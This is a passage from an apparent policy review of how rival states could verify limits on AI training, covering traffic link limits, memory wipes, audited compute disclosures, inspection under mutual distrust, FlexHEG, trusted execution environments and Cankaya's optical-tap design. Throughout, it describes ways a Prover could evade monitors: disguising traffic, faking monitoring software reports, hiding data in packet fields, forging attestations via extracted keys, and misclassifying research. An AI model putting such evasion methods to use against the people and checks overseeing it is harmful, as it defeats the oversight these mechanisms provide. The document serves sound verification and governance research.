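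Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested traffic monitoring on two machines with two AI chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the machines, while answering text requests averaged about 10 KB/s. Low-communication training, in which the machines exchanged data only every 500 steps, reduced total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which an alarm set at 1 MB/s easily detected. They call this a naive attempt at evasion, and a determined Prover would put more effort into disguising its traffic.

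The test also showed how a limit could affect honest users. Image generation peaked at about 0.7 MB/s, which is under a limit of 1 MB/s but over a limit of 0.1 MB/s. Another proposed alarm would go off at 2 GB of traffic in an hour, an average of about 0.56 MB/s, so an image service running at its peak for an hour would trigger it. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so approved models would need a separate route, with each file checked against the approved list.

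In the test, the monitoring software ran on the machines it monitored. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a Prover could trivially fake the software's reports. To withstand a hostile state, a limit would need separate hardware that the Prover cannot reprogram.

Link limits may also be ineffective against reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, because such training is largely inference and needs little communication.

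### Memory wipes

A rack that can barely communicate can still build up forbidden changes to a model in its own memory. Plan A therefore includes periodic memory wipes, after which the Prover may reload only approved material. With a link limit of 10 MB/s and a wipe every six hours, a rack can receive at most 216 gigabytes of new information between wipes, about a fifth of the trillion-byte update. Training methods that need each rack to work alone for long periods would lose their progress at every wipe.

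The Verifier needs proof that the Prover has erased everything. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, describes early experiments with a method called proof of secure erasure. The Verifier sends a short random key, which the Prover's machine uses to calculate enough data to fill its entire memory. The Verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations to check that this data fills the memory, which would leave no room for anything else.

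A cheater might leave some memory locations unfilled and calculate their contents only when asked. To prevent this, the protocol makes each value depend on a long chain of earlier ones and gives the Prover little time to answer. Amodo Design's calculations use a limit of one millisecond, in which the processor it tested could perform about 41,000 of the necessary steps. Working out a missing value would take at least 65,536 steps, so a correct answer within the limit shows that the value was already in memory.

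The process is still too slow for Plan A. Amodo Design estimated that wiping a GB200, a more recent NVIDIA system than the H100, could take more than 24 hours. Filling the disks takes nearly all of that time. A test disk advertised at 4,000 MB/s averaged about 170 MB/s when the team filled it completely, and a GB200 system may have 15 terabytes of disk storage. If the Verifier requires a daily wipe, one that takes 24 hours leaves no time for inference.

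Such a wipe would also be incomplete. By one reading of Amodo Design's estimates, it would miss more than 100 terabytes per rack, mostly spare disk storage that the computer cannot normally reach. That is enough for many copies of a trillion-weight model. The company expects that a minimal operating system would reduce the unwipeable remainder to less than 1 gigabyte, but that target seems to leave out the spare disk storage.

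Moving the disks out of the racks would help with both problems. Based on tests with older chips, Amodo Design estimates that it could wipe the remaining memory in one GB200 tray, a removable unit within the rack, in about 43 minutes. If all the trays in a rack could be wiped at the same time, a daily wipe would take up about 3 per cent of the rack's time, and a wipe every six hours about 12 per cent. Wiping them one after another would not work, because a cheater could move data from one tray to the next. Approved models would have to be loaded from storage outside the racks, and Amodo Design has yet to work out a suitable data centre layout.

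### The dispute over inference-only verification

How much these measures need to slow training depends partly on how much compute is hidden. Suppose undeclared chips make up 0.1 per cent of the total, the optimistic end of Plan A's range. If link limits slowed training on declared chips tenfold, the declared chips could still do about a hundred times as much training as the undeclared ones. Making the two equal would take a slowdown of about a thousandfold, or about seventyfold if 1.4 per cent of compute were hidden. On the rough estimate for low-communication training, a limit of 10 MB/s would slow training by far less than seventyfold.

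*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* takes a sceptical view. Its author argues that existing prototypes would hardly slow training at all, but that any one of three stronger checks would probably make training impractical with current methods. The checks are:

- The Verifier accounts for more than 95 per cent of the declared chips' computation or memory, which leaves little capacity for anything else.
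- Memory wipes take place every few minutes.
- Re-computation of outputs is so exact that a Prover can hide information in less than 0.01 per cent of them.

Wipes every few minutes look unrealistic while a single wipe takes 43 minutes. Accounting for computation is also difficult, because chips that generate text often use less than half their capacity for arithmetic and would need filler work to keep them busy. Accounting for memory avoids this problem. For re-computation, the essay estimates that about 1 per cent of outputs in existing prototypes could carry hidden information, which it considers a hundred times too high. Simulating a chip's rounding exactly, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* proposes, could reduce that share considerably.

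In a more hopeful note added later, the author describes proof of memory and re-computation as probably workable and expects prototypes within months. The essay estimates that the stronger checks could delay training by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough, but it does not extend that estimate to a period in which AI systems are rapidly inventing new training methods.

Other sources disagree about whether a rule should rest on the distinction between training and inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the split of compute between the two among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya argues that verifying such broad totals would not be enough to rule out secret development, because they reveal little about what the chips are doing. Both can be right, since inspectors may be able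 to measure the split easily in an honest data centre and still learn too little from it about a dishonest one.

Training and inference are also becoming less distinct. A company may use inference to serve customers or as part of a more complex training programme inside the lab (Ord, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, 2025). In the second case, a Prover could truthfully report the work as inference while using it to build a better model. A workable rule would therefore have to specify which models may run, who may receive their answers, and whether anyone may train on those answers.

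One reply in the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests starting with inference verification and relying on later audits of models until training verification is ready. This is sensible if governments need to begin a pause quickly. Link limits are cheap and reveal little about the Prover's work, so they are worth having even if they only make cheating slower. They should not be the main safeguard, because they cannot test whether an approved model produced an answer, while re-computation can. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop, so governments would have to fund it well before a pause to have it ready.

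### Company accounts of compute use

Some proposals aim to slow AI research by limiting the share of compute that a company spends on improving its models. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they divide compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors should verify the reports.

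Lifland thinks nearly every proposal to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, needs these disclosures. For example, to enforce a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model internally, auditors would have to confirm that no internal work used the model and that all chips were accounted for. They would also have to check that the company was not doing its research with models it had already released or a competitor's models. Even a rule that only requires safeguards depends on knowing that the company has not switched them off on chips the auditors cannot see.

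Lifland also argues that delaying only large training runs would leave companies free to keep improving their methods. A rival could steal those improvements during the delay, and the companies could make a sudden leap when it ended. Limiting research compute would slow the improvements. Lifland expresses medium confidence in the overall argument, which is clearer about why a slowdown would need disclosures than about whether auditors could make them reliable.

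*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how the reports would work. A company would log every piece of work with details such as the user, chip type, model, data and hours of use. It would convert the hours to a common unit and classify the work by whether it improves AI capabilities. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. In one illustration, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. Dean, Larsen and Lifland all worked on Plan A, so the two proposals do not independently support each other.

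Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline audit would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. The audit depends on records and classifications that the company produces. Without a limit, the company has little reason to distort them. Under a limit on capabilities research, it could do more of that research and stay ahead of its competitors by recording some of it under another heading. The audit could therefore work well for voluntary reports but fail once governments relied on it to verify a limit.

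Some misreporting could happen without anyone deciding to deceive the auditor. Dean and Larsen are especially concerned about compute outside the company and about capabilities research that the company classifies as something else. A team under pressure to meet a limit might rent chips from a supplier whose hours do not appear in the log. Researchers might sincerely describe a project as safety work even though it also makes the model more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but concede that many cases are borderline.

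They propose that companies state explicitly that they are not using outside compute or misclassifying research in these ways. A company that was doing so would then be making a false statement, rather than an omission that might have been innocent. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving the reports to a channel with greater legal liability, such as financial disclosures. Executives who face penalties for errors would have a reason to check the figures themselves, which could also help uncover misreporting by staff without the executives' knowledge.

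The disclosures would also address part of the problem that Ord raises. Dean and Larsen would have companies report separately how much of the compute used to serve customers produces material for later training. In one example, serving customers takes 19 per cent of compute, including 2 percentage points that produce such material.

Dean and Larsen argue that stronger audits could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under significant pressure to cheat. They estimated this figure rather than measuring it in trial audits, and how much the error matters depends on what the percentage refers to. If it means 6 per cent of the reported figure, a company that reports spending 20 per cent of its compute on capabilities research might really be spending about 21 per cent. If it means 6 percentage points of all compute, the true figure could be 26 per cent, which is 30 per cent more than reported.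 Under a limit of 10 per cent, which Lifland gives as an example, an error of 6 percentage points could let a company exceed the limit by 60 per cent undetected.

An error of that size might be acceptable for a general slowdown but not for a ban on individual large runs. Six per cent of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days. To enforce such a ban, the Verifier would still have to examine individual pieces of work.

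Even a perfect audit of a company's own chips would miss compute it bought from outside suppliers. To find it, auditors could ask cloud providers and competing AI companies how much compute they sold to the company and compare the answers with its accounts, much as bank auditors write directly to other banks. Domestic regulators could require suppliers to answer. The comparison would be less useful for verification between rival states, since a government that wanted to hide the work could order the company and its suppliers to give the same false figure.

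## Mutual distrust: when the inspector is also a suspect

A Verifier that can't rely on a rival government's figures has to collect its own evidence from inside the data centre, by sending inspectors or installing monitoring devices. Either could also be used to spy, so the Prover has just as much reason to watch the Verifier.

### Who distrusts whom

Under mutual distrust, the Prover may cheat, the Verifier may steal secrets or sabotage the data centre, and neither trusts the other's hardware. Manufacturers are also suspect, because whoever makes the chips or monitoring devices may be working for either side. Both parties may be honest, but neither will sign an agreement that is safe only if the other is honest.

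Shavit's inspection procedure gives the Prover some protection, since the weights stay in its own storage and inspectors read only hashes. But Shavit's calculations concern how a dishonest Prover might escape detection, and the Verifier's honesty matters much less to them. In the power-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues, only the Prover has a motive to misbehave. The Verifier trusts its meter, and the study does not address whether the Prover should trust it too. That question would arise between rivals, because a spy could use readings like those in Kimpson's later experiment to learn when a competitor had started work on its next model.

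A one-sided threat model is often good enough for domestic regulation, because a company rarely expects its regulator to build a competing model and can sue if officials leak its secrets. A state has no such recourse against a rival's intelligence agency.

Distrust of manufacturers also has some basis. Many of the AI chips in China come from NVIDIA, an American company, and US authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments. If US inspectors monitored a Chinese data centre, the Prover might suspect NVIDIA of working for the Verifier, and the Verifier might suspect the Prover of modifying the chips after delivery.

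A hostile Verifier could also do damage without stealing anything. It could use its devices to interrupt the Prover's work, or falsely report violations to hold back a competitor. The Prover needs its own copy of whatever the devices send so that it can dispute a false report.

### What the Verifier could steal

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists information to withhold from the Verifier: model weights, training data, customer data, evaluation sets and infrastructure details. Training methods also need protection, because a rival that learns them can build a comparable model more cheaply. Customer data includes private conversations and other companies' secrets. Infrastructure details, such as encryption keys and the guards' routines, could help a thief reach everything else.

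These secrets differ greatly in size, and so in how quickly they could leak. Suppose a monitoring device secretly sends out 1,000 bits per second, far slower than a 1990s telephone modem. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 × 10^12 bits and would take 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years, to leak. A one-megabyte description of a training method contains 8 million bits and would take just over two hours.

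| Secret | Approximate size | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at 1 kilobit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 22 million years |
| Model with 10 billion weights, 4 bits each | 5 gigabytes | 15 months | 110,000 years |
| Description of a training method | 1 megabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 years |
| User's conversation of 1,000 words | 6 kilobytes | 48 seconds | 48 days |
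| Encryption key | 256 bits | a quarter of a second | 6 hours |

A slow leak is therefore little threat to the weights of a very large model but a serious one to almost everything else. The weights are safe only if the limit applies to the whole data centre, because a thousand devices each leaking 1 kilobit per second could together send out the trillion-weight model in about three months. Keys are too short for any realistic limit to protect, so the Prover has to keep them away from the monitoring devices and change them often.

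Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit from escaping is probably futile. The parties would therefore have to agree on a tolerable rate of leakage, which need not be the same in both directions. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which examines how a Prover might smuggle data past the monitors, finds that tolerating a few kilobits per second makes defence substantially cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, a Prover would need about 50 years to smuggle out a secretly trained trillion-weight model. At the same rate, a spying Verifier could steal the training method in under half an hour. The Prover would therefore want a much stricter limit on the Verifier's devices than the Verifier needs on the Prover's cables.

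Legitimate reports leak a little as well. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit, so 3,000 of them carry at most 375 bytes, too little to describe a training method. But a Verifier that could ask any question could learn a lot from a few answers, since twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million. The parties should therefore fix the questions in advance. A hash can also reveal a record that is easy to guess, because the Verifier can hash every likely version and look for a match. Adding random data to the record before hashing prevents this.

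### One result that both sides can believe

When the Verifier and the Prover distrust each other, the Verifier must know that the result is genuine, and the Prover must know that no other information gets out. Specialists in nuclear arms control call the first requirement authentication and the second certification. For the checks that Cankaya and colleagues propose, authentication means that the Prover can't hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and certification means that the Prover can confirm that the Verifier receives only hashes.

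It is easy to give the Verifier results it can trust or to protect the Prover's secrets, but harder to do both. If the Verifier brings its own sealed equipment, it can believe the results, but the Prover can't tell what else the equipment records. Letting the Prover build the equipment keeps its secrets safe, but then the Verifier can't tell whether the results are real.

Nuclear inspectors face this problem when they try to confirm that a container holds a warhead. The warhead's radiation shows what it is made of, but a detailed measurement would also reveal parts of its design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a closed device that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, but the two governments never put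 it into use.

An information barrier still requires trust, because someone has to build it. The host could have designed it to show green whenever it receives a hidden signal, and the inspector could have added a memory that keeps the full measurement. Opening the box cannot rule out tampering if it contains modern chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A supplier might deliver a design with a hidden function, a factory might change how a circuit behaves by slightly altering the impurities that make silicon conduct, or someone might replace the chip inside its package. A software update cannot fix any of these once the device is in place.

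Random selection helps only if a laboratory can recognise tampering. A host could supply ten identical devices, from which the inspector picks one at random to install and takes the other nine home to dissect. If the laboratory always recognises tampering, a host that modifies one device has a one in ten chance of getting it installed undetected, and a host that modifies more is certain to be caught. But if each dissection has only an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing a modification, a host that modifies all ten will escape detection 63 per cent of the time. Some recent designs for AI data centres therefore have each side check the other's devices, rather than relying on any one device that both sides trust.

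### When enough transparency is too much

Even if the equipment works, the two sides may not be able to agree on how much an inspector should see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. A state could dispel fears of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but states refuse because the same access would help an enemy attack them.

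In their mathematical model, one state may arm and a second state monitors it. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

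For example, a Prover that would gain 120 by cheating, but would forfeit that gain and lose another 40 if caught, is deterred only if the probability of detection is above 0.75. If inspections with a detection probability above 0.6 would expose too many of its secrets, no agreement is acceptable to both sides. A less revealing method of inspection might raise that limit to 0.9, and the two sides could agree on any probability between 0.75 and 0.9. Better technology can therefore make an agreement possible even if the parties trust each other no more than before.

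In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether the inspected state is complying, no matter how quickly that state could build a decisive weapon. Perfect monitoring would leave the other state no worse off militarily than having no deal, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. However, the model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and costs almost nothing, and neither is true of monitoring AI chips.

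Coe and Vaynman support the theory with cases that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dock, where spies and journalists could see it. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because civilian factories could switch to military production. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

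An inspector can badly misread a refusal, as happened with Iraq. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors wanted to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but there they would also have seen how the guards protected Saddam. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide.

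Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off. That is hard to establish, because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied a US government that was also trying to bring down the regime. A narrower lesson for AI agreements is better supported, which is that treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as Shavit does, is fair only if the Prover has a safe way to comply.

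The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most hopeful case. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anytime, anywhere, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators later settled for close monitoring of one missile factory on each side. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but had different warheads. The United States devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing details of permitted ones. Both governments knew that some violations might still go undetected. The Soviet leadership had also come to believe that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

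*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* doubts that AI can follow this example, because experts have no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful system before it does harm. This objection is strong against a ban on dangerous models but weaker against limits on how much compute a run may use or which models may run, because re-computation can give a result that both sides can check.

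Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worst when a forbidden activity resembles a civilian one and when other secrets are kept in the same place. AI training meets both conditions. The records that would prove a data centre's compliance are themselves secret, whereas a missile factory's secrets are next to the thing inspectors want to see. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, which protects military secrets but not the models.

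States can use satellites and spies to monitor the construction of data centres, much as they once monitored battleships. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can't reliably learn the details of another's computations with these methods. Verifying a limit on the number of large data centres might therefore take few inspections, but verifying a limit on training requires the Prover's cooperation.

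### Are the secrets worth protecting?

Proposals differ over how much secrecy an agreement has to preserve. Plan A accepts wide transparency between the United States and China, including jointly audited data centres, but most proposals for agreements between states assume that a government would refuse terms that exposed its secrets. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

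*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for more openness in what companies publish, though not in what inspectors see. It recommends that employees of leading AI companies push their companies to publish general technical information, such as how a model's abilities depend on compute, data and design. Leading companies in both countries probably know most of this already, so publishing it is unlikely to change the balance between them. This argument is convincing for general facts about the science of AI, but not for a method that only one company has discovered.

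A pause would make some leaks less harmful, because a state that may not train new models has little immediate use for a stolen training method. But the method could still be valuable to anyone with hidden chips, and it would become valuable again if the agreement collapsed, which Plan A says might well happen. Even equal access would not harm both sides equally, since the country with the better methods has more to lose. Between the wars, US officials similarly thought they would give away more through inspections than they learned.

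The best case is therefore for selective transparency. States can share totals, such as how many chips they have and how much of the chips' time goes to training, at little risk. Weights and unpublished methods need protection even in an otherwise very open agreement.

### Abuse of inspection powers

A Verifier with no interest in stealing a model could still misuse its access. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that others could use verification mechanisms to do harm, and that research on them could help people evade them. Within its own country, a government with monitoring devices in every large data centre might be tempted to read its citizens' conversations with chatbots, or to make life difficult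 for companies it dislikes.

Baker and colleagues propose several guardrails, including using technology that confirms compliance without revealing the underlying data and monitoring only large-scale computing. The second leaves universities and small companies alone, but it does little for the privacy of ordinary users, whose conversations with popular chatbots run on the chips that the rule covers. Protecting those users requires limits on what the Verifier can read.

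Baker and colleagues also propose that the parties vet monitoring devices extensively and restrict what the devices can do. Vetting can't rule out every hidden function, so the restrictions matter more. A device that can only observe traffic is less dangerous than one that can also halt it, even if a spy has tampered with both.

They are especially cautious about mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, such as chips that need a licence from the Verifier to keep working, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But if the Prover's approval is required, the Prover can veto its own punishment. Requiring approval from any two of three parties, with a neutral state as the third, would prevent both this veto and a shutdown by the Verifier alone.

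Much then depends on the neutral party. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar solution for inspections, in which a third party sees everything and reveals only whether the inspected state is complying. This removes the trade-off between transparency and security in principle, but both sides have to believe that the third party is impartial and able to do the job, and it would be an obvious target for spies from every country with an interest in AI.

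### What Washington and Beijing might accept

In a joint paper from November 2026, Shih and colleagues suggest turning broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. They do not speak for their governments. They write that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take further research, testing and discussions with public authorities and companies.

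Making claims concrete should help with secrecy as well as clarity. A Verifier confirming that a data centre runs only approved models has to compare computations with a list of those models, but one confirming that a company is not working on dangerous AI might have to read the company's research notes, which few companies or governments would allow.

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have been less ambitious. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two sides, despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft, agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Each government would decide what to report, so the system would expose few secrets but also verify very little, since a government could stay silent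 about an incident.

The Prover would accept stricter checks more readily if it got something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable verification of how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the sweeping US bans on selling them. China would gain access to better chips, US companies would gain customers, and the US could still restrict the military uses it is concerned about.

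Rivals sometimes accept intensive monitoring sooner than their relations would suggest. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that had expected the other side to deceive them may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If the same happens with AI, the outcome will depend on what verification equipment is ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. If the chance came sooner, negotiators would have to choose between a weaker agreement and inspections that reveal more than either side wants.

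## Checking systems built without a commonly trusted chip

Negotiators could avoid that choice if they had equipment that gave the Verifier a reliable answer and no other information. A chip that both sides trusted would do this, but rivals would struggle to agree on one. Newer designs work without one, either by having each side watch the other's machines or by using a mathematical proof.

| Approach | What the Verifier must trust | What the Prover must trust | Typical failure |
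|---|---|---|---|
| One device for both sides | The device's design, factory and casing | The same | One side finds a flaw and keeps it secret |
| Devices that check each other | Its own processors, and simple optical parts | Its own processors, and the same optical parts | Both sides' processors share a flaw, or information bypasses the monitored cables |
| Re-computation on the Verifier's machine | Its own machine | The walls and cables around that machine | The machine leaks the Prover's secrets |
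| Re-computation on the Prover's machine | That the machine cannot know which answer to give | Its own machine | The machine confirms a false record |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the program that checks proofs | The mathematics and the program that makes proofs | An error in either program |

### A device for both sides

The most ambitious proposal for a shared device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a small second computer called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can examine it and sign statements about it with a secret key. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can combine their statements, so a Verifier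 could learn that a model took less than a certain number of FLOPs to train without learning the exact number or anything about the method. The devices could also show that no run above a given size had ever taken place on a particular set of chips, which is very hard to establish from outside.

The enclosure protects the key. If its sensors detect tampering, a circuit wipes the secrets from both chips and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

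Both sides would have to trust FlexHEG's design, the factories that make it, and the enclosure's ability to withstand attack by a state laboratory. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and let the parties monitor the supply chain. That helps, but publishing the design doesn't prove that the chip inside the enclosure matches it. If a state secretly learned to extract the keys, it could sign false statements for its own chips, and a Verifier that relied on FlexHEG alone would have no other evidence to check them against.

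Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the framework is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the framework as being in early design.

### Security features already on sale

Many processors already have a simpler form of protection called a trusted execution environment, which runs a program in isolation so that the computer's owner cannot read or change it. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. Companies sell this as confidential computing. NVIDIA's H100 supports it, and according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, cloud providers including Google, Azure and Tencent rent out virtual machines with this protection.

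Baker and colleagues describe how a Verifier might use such features. The Prover declares whether a job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be. System software on the chip compares this declaration with the code and data, then issues a certificate that the Verifier can test later.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) reports a working prototype for a related task. It loaded a model, an auditor's program and a set of test questions into a protected environment on Amazon's servers, then produced a signed result. Running the tests this way cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work.

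These features were a reasonable way to address a customer's distrust of a cloud company's staff, but they are poorly suited to arms control. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA's H100 documentation excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the protection covers. A Prover that owns the building can attempt those attacks unobserved and with no time limit.

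In 2025, university researchers published several physical attacks on trusted execution environments, including one called TEE.fail. With access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, the researchers extracted secrets from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors, including keys used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation for a program that never ran. The attacks also weaken NVIDIA's protection, which partly depends on the main processor in the same server.

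An attestation from a chip in the Prover's possession is therefore weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger if guards and cameras keep the Prover's staff away from the server, but the parties would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and rivals have reason not to.

### Cankaya's design, from cable to verdict

Cankaya advises researchers to largely give up on trying to build general-purpose chips that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades working on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design lets each side use processors that only it trusts, and arranges the cables so that each side can check what the other's processors send.

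The Prover first divides its AI chips into groups, perhaps of a few hundred each, and isolates every group except for monitored links. On each link, a splitter divides the light in the optical fibre and sends a copy of the traffic to a network tap. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the traffic itself. Cankaya wants the tap's logic fixed in its circuits so that an attacker cannot reprogram it.

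The Prover does not have to trust the tap, because a second splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The Prover can then recompute the hashes to confirm that the tap has added nothing.

Later, the Verifier challenges a random sample of the records. A hash doesn't show whether the traffic behind it was a customer's question or part of a software update, so the Prover also supplies an index of what each group of hashes represents. The Verifier can use the index to choose relevant records without trusting it, because the next stage tests it.

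That stage takes place in an isolated room at the Prover's site, which may hold no more than three racks of equipment. The Verifier's challenges enter through a one-way optical link that has only a laser at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. The Prover supplies the requested records, and the machines in the room check them against the hashes and re-run the work.

Re-running a large model in a reasonable time requires a fast AI chip, which is too complex for either side to vouch for. Cankaya therefore divides the job between two machines. A small, simple computer called the instructor holds the claimed answer. It sends only the inputs to the fast machine, called the executor, then compares the result with the claim. The executor doesn't receive the claimed answer because, if compromised, it could copy that answer and make a false record pass.

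This precaution can fail if the executor contains the same hidden modification as the machine that did the original work, because it might independently produce the same false answer. Each side therefore runs its own instructor and executor, preferably with different hardware and software, and the two sides compare outputs. A hidden modification would then go unnoticed only if it were present in both sides' equipment.

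Finally, the Verifier's machine sends the verdict out of the room as light pulses. The Verifier could use the timing or colour of these pulses to hide extra information, so a device belonging to the Prover receives the message, converts it to an electrical signal and sends it out as new light at a different time. The Prover could use that device to change the verdict, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the Verifier's machine for comparison.

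The only parts both sides have to trust are optical components, such as splitters and one-way links, and the enclosures around the equipment. Because the optical components contain no computing logic, a laboratory can take one apart and work out what it does far more easily than with a chip. Cankaya wants them to be easy to swap, so that either side can demand one for examination at any time.

The design can still fail in several ways:

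- A flaw common to both sides' processors would defeat the comparison.
- Information could bypass the cables altogether, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya recommends jamming and power-line filters as the first defences.
- Someone could replace equipment by hand. The design depends on cameras, sensors or guards throughout its operation, because Cankaya doubts that tamper-evident seals alone will stop a state in the near future.
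- Even a deliberate fault can carry a message. If the Verifier's machine can choose whether a check fails, each failure reveals one bit, so the parties need to agree on a limit.

The last two matter most in the isolated room, where the Verifier's programmable machines handle weights and customer data. Even a few leaked bits could be important there. The room is small enough to guard far more strictly than a whole data centre.

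### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues worked out the first stage in more detail for a whole cluster of 100,000 chips or more. Their Secure Gateway Device sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world, just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. It hashes the content of every data packet so that the Verifier can challenge it later.

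Hashing alone would not stop a Prover from hiding data in packet fields whose values are normally arbitrary, such as connection numbers. Later re-computation could not reproduce this data. The device therefore overwrites these fields, and it also evens out the timing of packets. The new values must be unpredictable, because predictable connection numbers would help criminals hijack connections. But if either party supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them.

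The two sides therefore generate the numbers together, using a coin-flip protocol. To generate one random digit, each side picks a digit and gives the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their digits and use the last digit of the sum. If the Prover picked 7 and the Verifier picked 5, the result is 2. The result is random as long as one side picks at random, and the commitments prevent either side from changing its digit after seeing the other's.

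The Prover has to store all the data it hashed for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a chatbot sends each token (a word or part of one) separately with about 200 bytes of packaging. A data centre producing 100 million tokens a second would then store about 1.7 petabytes a day, or 630 petabytes a year. The Prover could store much less by bundling tokens together, or by keeping only what it needs to regenerate the traffic exactly.

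The device monitors the outer boundary to make the results of a forbidden computation very difficult to get out. It does not directly stop the computation itself. It is a strong obstacle to someone who wants to train a model in one place and use it elsewhere, but a weaker one if the Prover can use the model inside the same building. Taps on the cables between chips would help, but those cables carry far more data, and Cankaya expects that monitoring training there would require sampling the traffic.

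### Whose machine re-runs the work

A simpler system could omit Cankaya's paired machines and re-run the sample on one side's hardware. The parties would again have to choose between exposing the Prover's secrets to the Verifier's machine and risking a false confirmation from the Prover's machine. Withholding the claimed answer from the Prover's machine reduces that risk, provided the machine had no earlier chance to store the answer.

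Commercial services have a milder version of this problem. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a platform whose operator publishes an encrypted log of each request and answer. For a limited time, anyone may demand a re-run, and because the software always gives identical results, the checker can compare the two answers byte by byte. One honest checker can expose a false answer. However, the re-run happens in a trusted execution environment, so the check's privacy and reliability depend on the hardware features that rival states have reason to doubt.

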